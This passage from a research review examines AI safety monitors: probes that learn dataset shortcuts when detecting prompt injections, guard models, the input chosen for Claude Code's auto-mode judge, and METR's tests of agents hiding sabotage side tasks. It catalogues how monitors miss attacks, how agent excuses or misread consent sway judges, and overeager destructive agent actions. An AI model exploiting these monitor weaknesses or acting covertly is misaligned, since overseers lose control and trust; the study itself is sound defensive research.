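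Based on the published dataset sizes, a rule that used only a prompt's source dataset, and always gave that dataset's more common label, would be right about 90% of the time. It would be useless on a new dataset. The probes had access to information about the source dataset, since a second classifier could identify it from Llama's activations 89% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

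Datasets with only one label explain only part of the problem. On five of the mixed datasets, accuracy was 12.5 points lower on average when Fomin held that dataset out of training. Harmful and harmless prompts in a mixed dataset may also differ in irrelevant ways, for instance if they come from different websites.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested a more extreme case. They trained each probe on one malicious dataset and one harmless dataset, so any difference between the two predicted the label. The probes on Llama 3.1 8B were over 99% accurate on new prompts from the same two datasets. But the probes caught only 7.5% or 29% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, depending on the malicious dataset used in training. On AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, they caught 15% or 42%.

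Fomin's probe on the same model was trained on 16 datasets and caught 43% of HarmBench and 91% of AdvBench. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different linear classifiers. But it fits the earlier argument that the number of sources matters more than the number of examples.

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o make malicious prompts harmless while keeping their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless, compared with 83% to 100% when GPT-4o also changed the phrasing. The probes had apparently learned the phrasing of requests in the malicious datasets more than their content.

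### The retention score

To find shortcuts, Fomin checked how much each feature's weight depended on any one dataset. Let *w*ⱼ be the weight of feature *j* after training on all the datasets, and *w*ⱼ(−*i*) its weight after training on all except dataset *i*. The retention score is the smallest ratio of the two:

*r*ⱼ = minᵢ [*w*ⱼ(−*i*) / *w*ⱼ].

A score near 1 means the weight stays about the same whichever dataset is left out. A negative score means the weight changes sign.

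In the invented example below, a positive weight counts towards "malicious". One feature is active on text formatted as an email, and the other on orders to ignore earlier instructions. The Enron emails are all harmless, while every LLMail email contains injected instructions.

| Training data | Weight of email layout | Ratio | Weight of "ignore instructions" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All datasets | 0.8 | | 2.0 | |
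| All except Enron | 1.5 | 1.88 | 2.1 | 1.05 |
| All except LLMail | −0.6 | −0.75 | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| All except any other dataset | 0.8 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 1.00 |

The email feature has a retention score of −0.75, which Fomin would record as zero, and the other feature has a score of 0.85. When trained without LLMail, the probe learns that email layout is a sign of safety. If it then classifies LLMail, the email feature lowers the score of every attack.

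Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this definition, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama (28%), and 22 of 50 were on Gemma (44%). The share depends heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, it would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so they would have passed a simple check of how well they separated the classes.

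The score can also miss shortcuts, because it is computed by removing only one dataset at a time. If two datasets share a quirk, a feature that detects it may keep its weight when either one is removed. HarmBench and AdvBench are a likely example, since their prompts produce similar activations. The probe caught 71% of their prompts on average when only one of them was held out at a time, but 45% when both were held out.

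### Seven attempts to close the gap

Fomin tried seven ways to make the probes less dependent on the datasets. The first six used Llama and the last used Gemma.

| Method | Change in accuracy on held-out datasets (points) |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training: penalise activations that reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Project out the directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give every dataset the same total weight in training | −1.0 |
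| Do the same, but less strongly | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Set the 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

None of the removal methods came close to recovering the performance lost on new datasets. Fomin did not search all possible settings, and the results of adversarial training varied between runs, so a better version may exist. The classification instruction that David and Fomin later tested improved performance on new datasets more, without removing any features.

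The projection result helps to explain the failures. Fomin trained a classifier to name the dataset, found the 16 directions in Llama's activations that it relied on most, and removed them. If *h* is the list of activations and *u*₁ to *u*₁₆ are those directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, the safety probe receives

*h*′ = *h* − Σₖ (*u*ₖ·*h*)*u*ₖ.

The directions that identified the dataset also carried information the safety probe used. They held 9.2% of the probe's weight, compared with 0.4% for 16 random directions. Removing random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average, so the loss in accuracy came from what these directions contained.

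The effects on individual datasets were much larger than the average. Accuracy rose by 21 points on LLMail and fell by 34 points on InjecAgent. For example, a direction that indicates a tool's output may identify InjecAgent and also help the probe detect an instruction where there shouldn't be one. Deleting that direction removes both signals. Fomin considers this overlap consistent with the gap but not proof of its cause.

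Zeroing the 14 shortcuts on Llama lowered the average AUC on mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap, and suggests that other features make up for the missing ones. This is plausible because the probe had thousands of other features, many of which could carry the same information about the dataset. The test also gave removal an advantage that a real developer would not have, because the retention scores came from all the datasets, including those used for testing.

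### Sparse features

Fomin identified the shortcuts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given token. The autoencoder for Llama turns 4,096 activations into 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept a person can recognise, so a developer can see what a classifier relies on.

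A classifier that uses only a few such features ignores a lot of information. In a LessWrong discussion, Marks, a co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, said the underlying hypothesis was that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts. Marks thought it might have been true but found the arguments for it somewhat weak.

The results are mostly negative. On Llama, a probe on sparse features had an AUC of 0.838 on held-out datasets, compared with 0.912 for the probe on raw activations. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found that probes on sparse features did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in new kinds of prompts.

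Gemma was an exception, where the sparse probe was 76% accurate on held-out datasets and the raw probe was 68% accurate. But Fomin also reports an AUC of 0.920 for Gemma, which suggests that the raw probe ranked prompts well and lost accuracy because its fixed threshold did not suit the new datasets. If so, a new threshold might have recovered some of that loss without changing the features.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports a broader test on 113 classification tasks, most of them unrelated to safety. The researchers varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, made one class rare and gave up to half the examples the wrong label. The sparse probes used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the classes. When data were scarce or one class was rare, adding sparse probes to the available methods and picking the best on validation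 data did not improve results on average. With wrong labels, ordinary logistic regression did better than a sparse probe.

By the variance argument, the small samples should have favoured the method that ignores more. But its rival, a logistic regression with a tuned ridge penalty, already has low variance. A sparse probe also has a source of variance that a tally with fixed cues does not, because its 16 features are chosen from many thousands using the sample.

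Kantamneni and colleagues also tested eight tasks under distribution shift, where sparse probes often did worse than logistic regression. On three of these tasks, they tried to remove the unreliable features. They generated descriptions of the top eight features and had OpenAI's o1 model rank the features by relevance, given how the test data would differ. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while the third task needed all eight. The gains were far smaller than the losses from the shift.

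One task was to recognise whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". The best feature was clearly relevant, not a shortcut in the usual sense, and had an AUC of 0.99 in English. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it was not active on the French phrase at all.

### Word counts as a baseline

Even a classifier that only counts words should do well on a test that rewards shortcuts. Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes on counts of words and short phrases, and it was 84% to 100% accurate on new prompts from the training datasets. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a similar method reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxic language and jailbreaks. These figures cast doubt on the tests, but they do not show that word counts would work in deployment, because neither comparison used data from new sources.

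In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained several classifiers on 694 prompts from three datasets and tested them on three other collections. Their word-count method gives less weight to words that occur in many prompts. They compared it with other methods, including fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two older language models.

On a mixture of harmful requests and ordinary instructions, word counts had an AUC of only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for RoBERTa. Adding a few hand-written cues, such as whether a prompt mentions the system prompt or tells the model to disregard its rules, raised the AUC to 0.74. People had chosen these cues without looking at the test data, so the improvement is some evidence that general knowledge can identify features that transfer.

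The word-count classifier had the highest macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes), about 0.81, on a collection where one would expect it to fail. The collection's harmless prompts contain, by design, words that are common in attacks, such as "ignore". Akinrele and Gowda suggest that the attacks had very distinctive wording.

The lead depended on the threshold. At a false-positive rate of 5%, word counts caught an average of 54% of the attacks across three small sets of training prompts, while DeBERTa caught 60%. DeBERTa's rate varied more between sets, with a standard deviation of 37 points compared with 10 for word counts. In another comparison on outside data, McKenzie and colleagues found that a word-count classifier did significantly worse than their attention probe, even though both were trained on the same synthetic conversations.

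### Guard models on unseen prompts

Guard models are classifiers that a company has already trained, so their users cannot hold out a dataset from training, but they can write new prompts to test them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts present a harmful request as research or business. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on public prompts, at 91%, but got only 34% of the new ones right. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell less, from 56% to 50%.

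Young's conclusion that the second model generalises better is doubtful. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 were meant to be blocked, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 93%. The two models with the highest scores on the new prompts each flagged over a third of the harmless prompts in the full test, while Qwen3Guard flagged 9%. Young also wrote the new prompts to be difficult, so the drop shows that guard models can miss unfamiliar attacks, but not how much of the public score came from training on the same prompts.

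Young also suggests that smaller guard models may overfit less, because Llama Guard 3 was more accurate with one billion weights (60%) than with eight billion (48%). But the smaller model caught 58% of harmful prompts and flagged 36% of harmless ones, while the larger one caught 22% and flagged 3%. Their informedness was almost the same (0.22 and 0.19), so most of the difference in accuracy came from how readily each model flagged prompts.

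For a fairer comparison, Fomin set the probe's threshold so that its false-positive rate matched each rival's. The table gives the share of attacks caught. The probe had not been trained on the dataset used for each test, but the guard models may have been trained on some of these public prompts. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model far weaker than current ones.

| Attack | Llama Guard 3 | Probe at the same rate (3.0%) | Prompt Guard 2 | Probe at the same rate (0.4%) | LLM judge | Probe at the same rate (4.4%) |
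|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 97% | 64% | 37% | 46% | 86% | 67% |
| Jailbreaks | 29% | 56% | 49% | 20% | 60% | 63% |
| Injections in emails and documents | 27% | 60% | 37% | 21% | 7% | 65% |
| Password extraction | 15% | 54% | 100% | 12% | 32% | 63% |

Llama Guard did best on the open requests for harmful content that Meta had trained it to recognise. The probe did better on the other attacks at that rate, but at 0.4% it did worse than Prompt Guard on most of them. This ranking is weak evidence about simplicity, since each monitor was trained on different examples. The judge had no fitted weights that could depend on dataset quirks, yet it missed almost all the injections. When Wang and colleagues asked three small models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models were 96% to 100% accurate on AdvBench and HarmBench, whose prompts are openly harmful.

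A test of whether a detector transfers has to hold out sources of harmless prompts as well as families of attacks. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) presents a detector that caught 99.98% of attacks from families held out of training, with no false positives. But the harmless prompts in the test came from the same pool as those in training, so a detector that had learned to recognise this pool and flag everything else would have done just as well.

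### Knowing which features to drop

Finding a shortcut is often easier than deciding what to do about it. In a dataset of human and AI writing, Kantamneni and colleagues found that a feature active mostly on punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that sparse features are good for this kind of discovery but may be less useful for acting on concepts people already know.

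Removing features can work when people know in advance which ones are irrelevant. Marks gives the example of a classifier that predicts a person's occupation from a short biography, after training on data in which gender and occupation go together. Marks and colleagues knew that gender should not count and had removed the gender features by hand, without needing examples that separated gender from occupation. Deleting gendered words from the biographies, which requires the same knowledge, also worked well in another test.

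A monitor's developer rarely knows whether a feature such as email layout is an accident of the training data or a real sign of risk, since an agent that reads strangers' emails may face more attacks. The right weight for the feature depends on where the operator will use the monitor, but the retention score comes only from past sources. Fomin's experiments did not include a fair test of automatic removal, which would set one dataset aside, calculate retention on the others, remove the features with low scores and only then test on the dataset that was set aside.

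Even then, removing a feature completely may go too far. If a feature keeps 40% of its weight when one unusual dataset is left out, the other datasets support a smaller weight, not zero. Fomin multiplies each feature's contribution by its retention score when explaining why the probe flagged a prompt, but not when deciding whether to flag it.

Another option is to change the training data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. *UniGuard* (2026) trained a small guard model on several versions of each case, including a single prompt, a conversation and a record of an agent's actions. A harmful case stays harmful in every version, so its format does not predict the label. The model improved substantially on formats it had not trained on, but the paper does not claim that it can handle new tools, policies or kinds of harm.

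## Monitors that do not read the agent's reasoning or tool results

Besides removing features from a classifier, a developer can remove whole kinds of text from what an LLM judge reads. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic's judge reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's comments on those calls or the tool results. Many people now depend on that choice, since auto mode was the default starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

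### How auto mode decides

An action goes through up to three steps. Claude Code first allows the harmless tools on its fixed list and anything the user's rules permit. It ignores very broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because the judge would otherwise never receive the most dangerous actions. Next, it allows edits to files inside the project, which the user can review and undo through version control. Everything else goes to the judge, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

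The second step can let harm through no matter what the judge reads. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested auto mode with deliberately ambiguous requests. Auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions across 128 scenarios, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* But 93 of the 253 actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which the judge never received. Changing what the judge reads would not have prevented any misses among them.

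The judge works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it rereads the same input, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of cases.

| Cases | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
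| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

For every 10,000 harmless calls, the second stage removes about 810 of 850 false flags. It also lets through about five more of the 52 overeager actions. A later section covers when this tradeoff is worthwhile.

The 17% miss rate is based on nine misses in 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. All 52 are cases that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards. The set therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.

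### What happened when Anthropic changed the input

Anthropic left out the agent's own text because the agent might persuade the judge with an excuse, such as that the user implicitly approved the action earlier. It left out tool results because an attacker can plant instructions in them. Anthropic argues that the judge can usually do without tool results. If a file tells the agent to send its passwords to a website and the agent tries to do so, the judge can block the request without having read the file.

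When Anthropic also gave the judge the agent's messages and the tool results, the judge did worse on the overeager actions. When the judge saw only tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

This is the most direct evidence from a deployed monitor that reading less can help, but Anthropic gives no figures, so we don't know how large the drop in performance was. Anthropic also added the agent's messages and the tool results together, so either could have caused the drop. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and that it contains less of the agent's own framing, but the test can't separate these two explanations. The result for tool calls alone is even harder to interpret, because the judge also blocked more harmless actions.

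The user's messages can also mislead the judge. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to a program) as permission to overwrite the shared history. This may explain why the judge missed fewer unsafe actions when it read only tool calls, although it then also couldn't see when the user had really consented. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions but found no wording that did more good than harm.

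*Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access various defences leave open, also suggests that the user's messages strongly influence auto mode's verdicts. To get a verdict on a particular tool call, the researchers used the system prompt to tell the agent to make that call. When they put the same instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call they presented.

Anthropic has since made the judge ignore the user's consent for one kind of action. Auto mode now has a category of actions that it should never approve, which covers sending code or secrets outside the organisation. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally. This prevents misread consent from letting those actions through, but it also blocks some that the user wanted.

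Leaving out tool results also removes evidence the judge may need. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the judge can't determine whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation to protect against planted instructions. Elsewhere in the system, a separate probe scans tool results before they reach the agent and adds a warning if they look like an attack.

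### Adding facts about the repository

Anthropic later improved the judge by giving it more information. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared those that got past auto mode. After the pilot, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the judge began receiving the repository's visibility (whether outsiders can read it) and its git state, including any work the user has not yet saved to the project's history. Anthropic also added rules about which data may go where.

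Apollo then retested the judge, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. On those unseen attacks, the judge caught about half of the ones it had previously missed and missed about 2% of the ones it had previously caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The new facts probably helped, because the same command can be harmless or harmful depending on them. Sending code to a repository is routine if the repository is private but may leak the code if it is public. A command that discards unsaved changes does no damage if there are none. But Anthropic changed the rules at the same time, so the facts may not account for all of the improvement. Anthropic also gives no false-positive rate for the new version, so some of the gain could have come from blocking more actions.

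Still, this result is hard to explain if a judge simply does better with a shorter input. The added facts come from a different source than the omitted text. Claude Code can look up a repository's visibility or its unsaved changes without relying on the agent's description of them.

### Comparisons with people and with Codex

Anthropic's best-known figures for auto mode compare it with human reviewers. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks in which they approved or refused an agent's actions. Once in each session, the company replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused six that auto mode allowed. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a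 session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

These figures are good evidence that people stop reading permission requests, but they don't show whether it helps to hide the agent's reasoning and tool results from the judge, because Anthropic did not vary what the judge read. A judge with the full transcript might have caught more or fewer than 89%. The test was also a poor way to learn whether an agent's excuses would mislead a judge that read them. Anthropic changed only the text of the request, so the agent had presumably written nothing to defend the dangerous command. The comparison also left out harmless commands, so a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

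A comparison with Codex seems more relevant because its reviewer reads tool outputs and the agent's visible updates. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attacks with planted instructions ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer.

Most of this difference comes from the underlying models. With no reviewer, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Codex's reviewer therefore stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would have worked. Auto mode had almost none to stop, so the test can't show which input is better.

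### Commands that do not reveal their effects

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a judge given different inputs. The tests use 102 purpose-built tasks in which a user asks an agent to run a tool, such as one that deploys a project, and the tool also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. The harmful code is in a script, a build file, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the tool in a twin is always a mistake.

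In some versions, the judge, which ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, also received a report of what the command did. The researchers' system, Caper, produces this report by running the command in a sealed copy of the workspace and recording which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. Caper undoes everything if the judge rejects the command. In another version, GPT-5.6 Luna predicted the effects by reading the command and the files it refers to.

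| What the judge read | Tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without a judge, 71.6% of the tasks ended in harm. When the judge saw only the command, its decisions depended mostly on the command's form. It blocked every safe twin in which the agent ran a script or a compiled program directly, but few of those in which the agent used a build file. Giving it the full dialogue prevented more harm but caused more false blocks. Giving it predicted effects made it more cautious without helping it recognise the safe twins, and it blocked every safe compiled program, whose code the predicting model couldn't read.

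The judge could decide most cases from the observed effects alone. Adding the dialogue to those effects raised harmful outcomes from one to eight and false blocks from zero to one. This is a less-is-more effect in an LLM judge, but it is small and comes from a single run of each task. The dialogue includes the user's request to run the tool, and the judge may sometimes have taken that request as consent to everything the tool did, as Anthropic's judge does.

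But these tasks can't show that a judge generally does well without the user's messages. The user never named the file that was damaged, so the user's wishes hardly mattered once the judge knew what had happened to it. If a user had asked the agent to delete a source file, a judge that saw only the command and its effects might well have blocked the deletion. Anthropic found that its judge made this error when it read only tool calls.

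Wu and colleagues also tested auto mode with its judge running on GPT-5.6 Luna instead of Anthropic's own model. It blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and also blocked 3.9% of the safe twins, so it didn't distinguish between them. Replacing auto mode's judge with Caper's, in the same version of Claude Code, cut the share of tasks that ended in harm from 62.7% to 6.9%. On a broader benchmark of risky coding tasks, the same replacement cut that share from 14.8% to 10.0%.

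Anthropic's argument that the judge rarely needs tool results depends on the danger being visible in the command. Auto mode's judge can assess a script that the agent wrote earlier in the session, because the code appears in a tool call. If the script was already in the project, its code appears only in a tool result, and only if the agent opened the file. But showing the judge every tool result would also expose it to any instructions planted in them. Caper's report avoids much of this exposure by recording what the command did, and it is short, with a median size of 0.9 kilobytes.

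However, when Wu and colleagues also removed the part of the report that shows how a file's contents changed, harmful outcomes rose from 7.8% to 13.7%. Without that part, an overwritten file looked like one that had only changed size.

### Irrelevant text and self-serving text

Text can mislead a judge because it is irrelevant or because its writer wants a particular verdict, and the difference matters. Suppose an agent writes "the user already approved this" before 60% of approved destructive actions and 50% of unapproved ones. The claim is then almost worthless as evidence. If half of all such actions are unapproved, reading it should lower a judge's estimate that the action is unapproved from 50% to about 45%. A judge that assumes agents write it before only 6% of unapproved actions will lower its estimate to 9%.

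The sentence should have a weight of −0.18 in log-odds, but the judge gives it −2.3. The correct weight is far less than half the judge's in size, which was the earlier cut-off for dropping a cue, so leaving the sentence out loses very little information and removes a large error.

Irrelevant text should also get a weight near zero. But it should cause a judge to make both false alarms and misses, and a more capable judge should learn to ignore it, whereas an excuse always pushes the judge towards approval. If irrelevance is the main problem, any padding of the same length should hurt the judge about as much as the agent's text does. If excuses are the main problem, the agent's text should mainly cause the judge to miss unsafe actions, and adding facts from other sources should be safe. The August changes to auto mode fit the second explanation better.

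Other evidence complicates the case for monitors that do not read the agent's reasoning. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how LLM judges react to procedural traces, written accounts of the steps a model claims to have taken. Five judges assessed restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria, with customer reviews as evidence. The researchers kept the reviews and the correct choice the same but varied the trace, which always argued for the recommendation. The table gives the average results when the reviews did not name the restaurant they described.

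| Trace | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% |
| Four-step summary | 99% | 50% |
| A step for each criterion | 100% | 60% |
| The same, plus a claim to have rechecked one criterion | 100% | 60% |

The detailed accounts made the judges more suspicious, not less. Chen and colleagues separate two quantities that accuracy mixes together. Let *H* be the share of wrong recommendations that a judge rejects, *F* the share of correct ones that it rejects, and *z* the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Then

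*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

*d*′ measures how well the judge separates wrong from correct, and *c* measures how much evidence it requires before rejecting. With the most detailed traces, *d*′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68 and *c* fell from −0.94 to −1.58. The judges needed less evidence to reject, but they were no worse at separating wrong from correct.

Length alone doesn't explain the shift, since the longest trace caused no more false rejections than the next longest. About 60% of the reasons the judge gave for false rejections were that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Naming the restaurant removed this complaint and reduced false rejections, but more detailed traces still caused more of them. A trace with more claims seems to give a judge more to find unproven.

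The effect also depended on the judge. One Qwen model's false rejection rate rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates of two Claude Opus models rose by only 8 and 11 points, and stayed about level once the reviews named the restaurants. Moving a threshold would not correct the shift in the Qwen model, because its average stated confidence was nearly the same when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4) as when it rightly accepted one (94.9).

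This is only weak evidence against persuasion, because the judges rejected nearly every wrong recommendation even when they saw no trace, and they could always see the review that exposed the error. Auto mode's judge has to decide what a user meant, often without such proof, so an excuse may influence its decision more.

Pramod and colleagues studied refusals, which should count in an agent's favour. They took records in which an agent carries out a harmful plan in small steps, cut each one off at the first harmful step and had the agent refuse instead. Monitors that rated the intent of the whole conversation scored the refusal between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10 on all but the smallest model, and flagged 82% to 99% of these records on most models. When the monitors saw the same conversation but rated the agent's current action, they scored the refusal about 1.

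A refusal often names the crime it declines to assist, so it can easily look like evidence of that crime. But the high score doesn't isolate the effect of the refusal, because the monitor also rated everything before it. With Gemma 4 as the monitor, 88% of the records were flagged before the agent refused, and only about 8% were first flagged at the refusal. An operator looking for malicious users might want flags on these records, which are errors only if the monitor's job is to stop the agent from doing harm.

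The wording of the question mattered even more for planted instructions. Every record in this part of the benchmark contains one, which the agent obeys in some records and ignores in others. When the Gemma monitor that read everything rated the conversation, its AUROC was 0.521, barely better than guessing. When asked about the agent's action, it reached 0.985, so hostile text in the tool results did not prevent good judgments. A monitor asked the same question about the current message alone reached 0.921, which shows that the surrounding record helped. Telling a monitor what to judge can provide some of the benefit of leaving text out.

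A small check by the same researchers supports leaving out the agent's own words. The Gemma monitor caught 35 of 50 harmful records. It caught 36 when they masked the user's stated intentions and 42 when they also masked the agent's narration. They kept the threshold fixed but did not report how masking changed the scores of harmless records, so masking may have made all records look more suspicious.

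### Reasoning that gives the agent away

Reading the agent's private reasoning can help a monitor a great deal, even though the agent being judged writes that text too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in January 2026. It gave agents an ordinary software task and a side task to complete without being noticed, such as installing a package with a known security hole. METR told the monitors only about the main task and had them estimate the probability that the agent was doing something else. It set each monitor's threshold to flag 5% of the runs with no side task.

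The monitors caught 80% of GPT-5's successful side tasks on average when they could read its reasoning as well as its actions and outputs, compared with 52% without the reasoning. METR first reported a gain of more than 50 percentage points and corrected it to about 28 in July 2026. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose only from 72% to 78%. METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, and the monitors were already catching most of its side tasks without them.

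METR held the false-positive rate fixed, so the gain should reflect better detection and not just more flags. But the thresholds are imprecise because each depends on about six innocent runs. The main task set also had only six tasks, and METR had not trained or prompted the agents to hide anything in their reasoning.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* similarly found that monitoring a model's reasoning was more effective than monitoring its actions alone in practical settings. According to a critique on LessWrong, only one of the paper's three types of test is informative about catching misbehaviour. The other two measure how well a model reports what influenced its answer and how fully it writes out its steps. This objection does not apply to METR's test, because its monitors had to detect something the agent had done.

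The reasoning of METR's agents often mentioned that they were doing something their monitor was not supposed to notice, which gave the monitor direct evidence against them. An overeager agent's reasoning presents the action as helpful, based on the same mistaken view of what the user wanted that led to the action, so reading it makes the action look justified. This difference would explain why METR's monitors gained from the agent's text and Anthropic's judge did not, although nobody has tested both kinds of agent with the same monitor.

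When deciding whether to leave a text out of the monitor's input, an operator therefore has to consider both who wrote it and whether the writer had any reason or opportunity to make the action look better than it was. This test clearly allows the monitor to see a file's contents before and after a command, but it rules out the agent's explanation to its user. It allows the agent's private reasoning only as long as the agent does not write it with the monitor in mind, a condition discussed in a later section.

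An operator could also let the agent's reasoning raise suspicion but never lower it, much as a developer can fix the sign of a weight. Excuses would then have no effect, but admissions would still count. Neither Anthropic nor METR tested this, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that some judges would raise more false alarms. Anthropic instead treats actions and reasoning as jobs for separate monitors. One blocks dangerous actions regardless of the agent's reasoning, and the other reads the reasoning for bad intent behind actions that look harmless.

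## How many actions to review at once

A developer can also limit how many actions a judge reviews at once. An agent can propose one action, wait for a verdict, run it and propose the next, or it can propose a batch and run nothing until the judge has approved all of it. Batches use fewer tokens per action because every call to the judge has to include the instructions and the user's goal. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, put this overhead at about 655 tokens per call, plus 135 for each action reviewed. That comes to 790 tokens per action when the judge reviews one at a time and 217 when it reviews eight. They mainly studied how reviewing more actions at once affects accuracy.

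### Pairs that differ in one action

Han and colleagues started with correct action sequences from two simulations, one of customer service at an online shop and the other, AppWorld, of an agent working across several apps. They made faulty sequences by replacing one write, an action that changes stored data. In the shop, half of the faulty writes got a detail wrong, such as exchanging an item for a variant the customer hadn't asked for. 30% made a change nobody had requested, and 20% changed something that belonged to another customer. The shop's software would have accepted all of them, so a judge could not reject them just for being malformed.

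Six LLM judges reviewed the last 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 actions of each sequence. The faulty write always came last, so the error and its position were the same at every length. Each judge assessed the correct and faulty versions in separate calls. Before collecting any verdicts, Han and colleagues fixed the main analysis, including how large a change would count as a rise or a fall.

Llama 3.3 70B, the main judge, caught 77% of the faulty shop sequences when it reviewed one action and 97% when it reviewed eight. But the share of correct sequences it rejected also rose, from 42% to 94%. A judge that rejects everything catches every error, so the catch rate alone doesn't show whether a judge is better or just stricter. The table therefore gives informedness, which also accounts for rejections of correct sequences.

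| Actions reviewed | Llama 3.3 70B, shop | Claude Opus 4.8, shop | GPT-5.6 Sol, shop | Llama 3.3 70B, AppWorld | Claude Opus 4.8, AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.346 | 0.953 | 0.858 | 0.501 | 0.658 |
| 2 | 0.602 | 0.806 | 0.710 | 0.336 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.347 | 0.677 | 0.442 | 0.322 | 0.349 |
| 5 | 0.108 | 0.258 | 0.092 | 0.305 | 0.290 |
| 8 | 0.035 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.185 | 0.289 |

All six judges did best when reviewing one or two actions at once in both settings. When reviewing eight at once, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected every shop sequence, correct or faulty.

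Llama did better with two shop actions than with one because it often rejected a correct single action over a mismatch that didn't exist. In one case, it did this even though the requested and proposed lists of items were identical. This weakness may depend on superficial features of the prompt, since adding meaningless filler to the one-action prompts cut the false rejections from 13 of 31 to 7.

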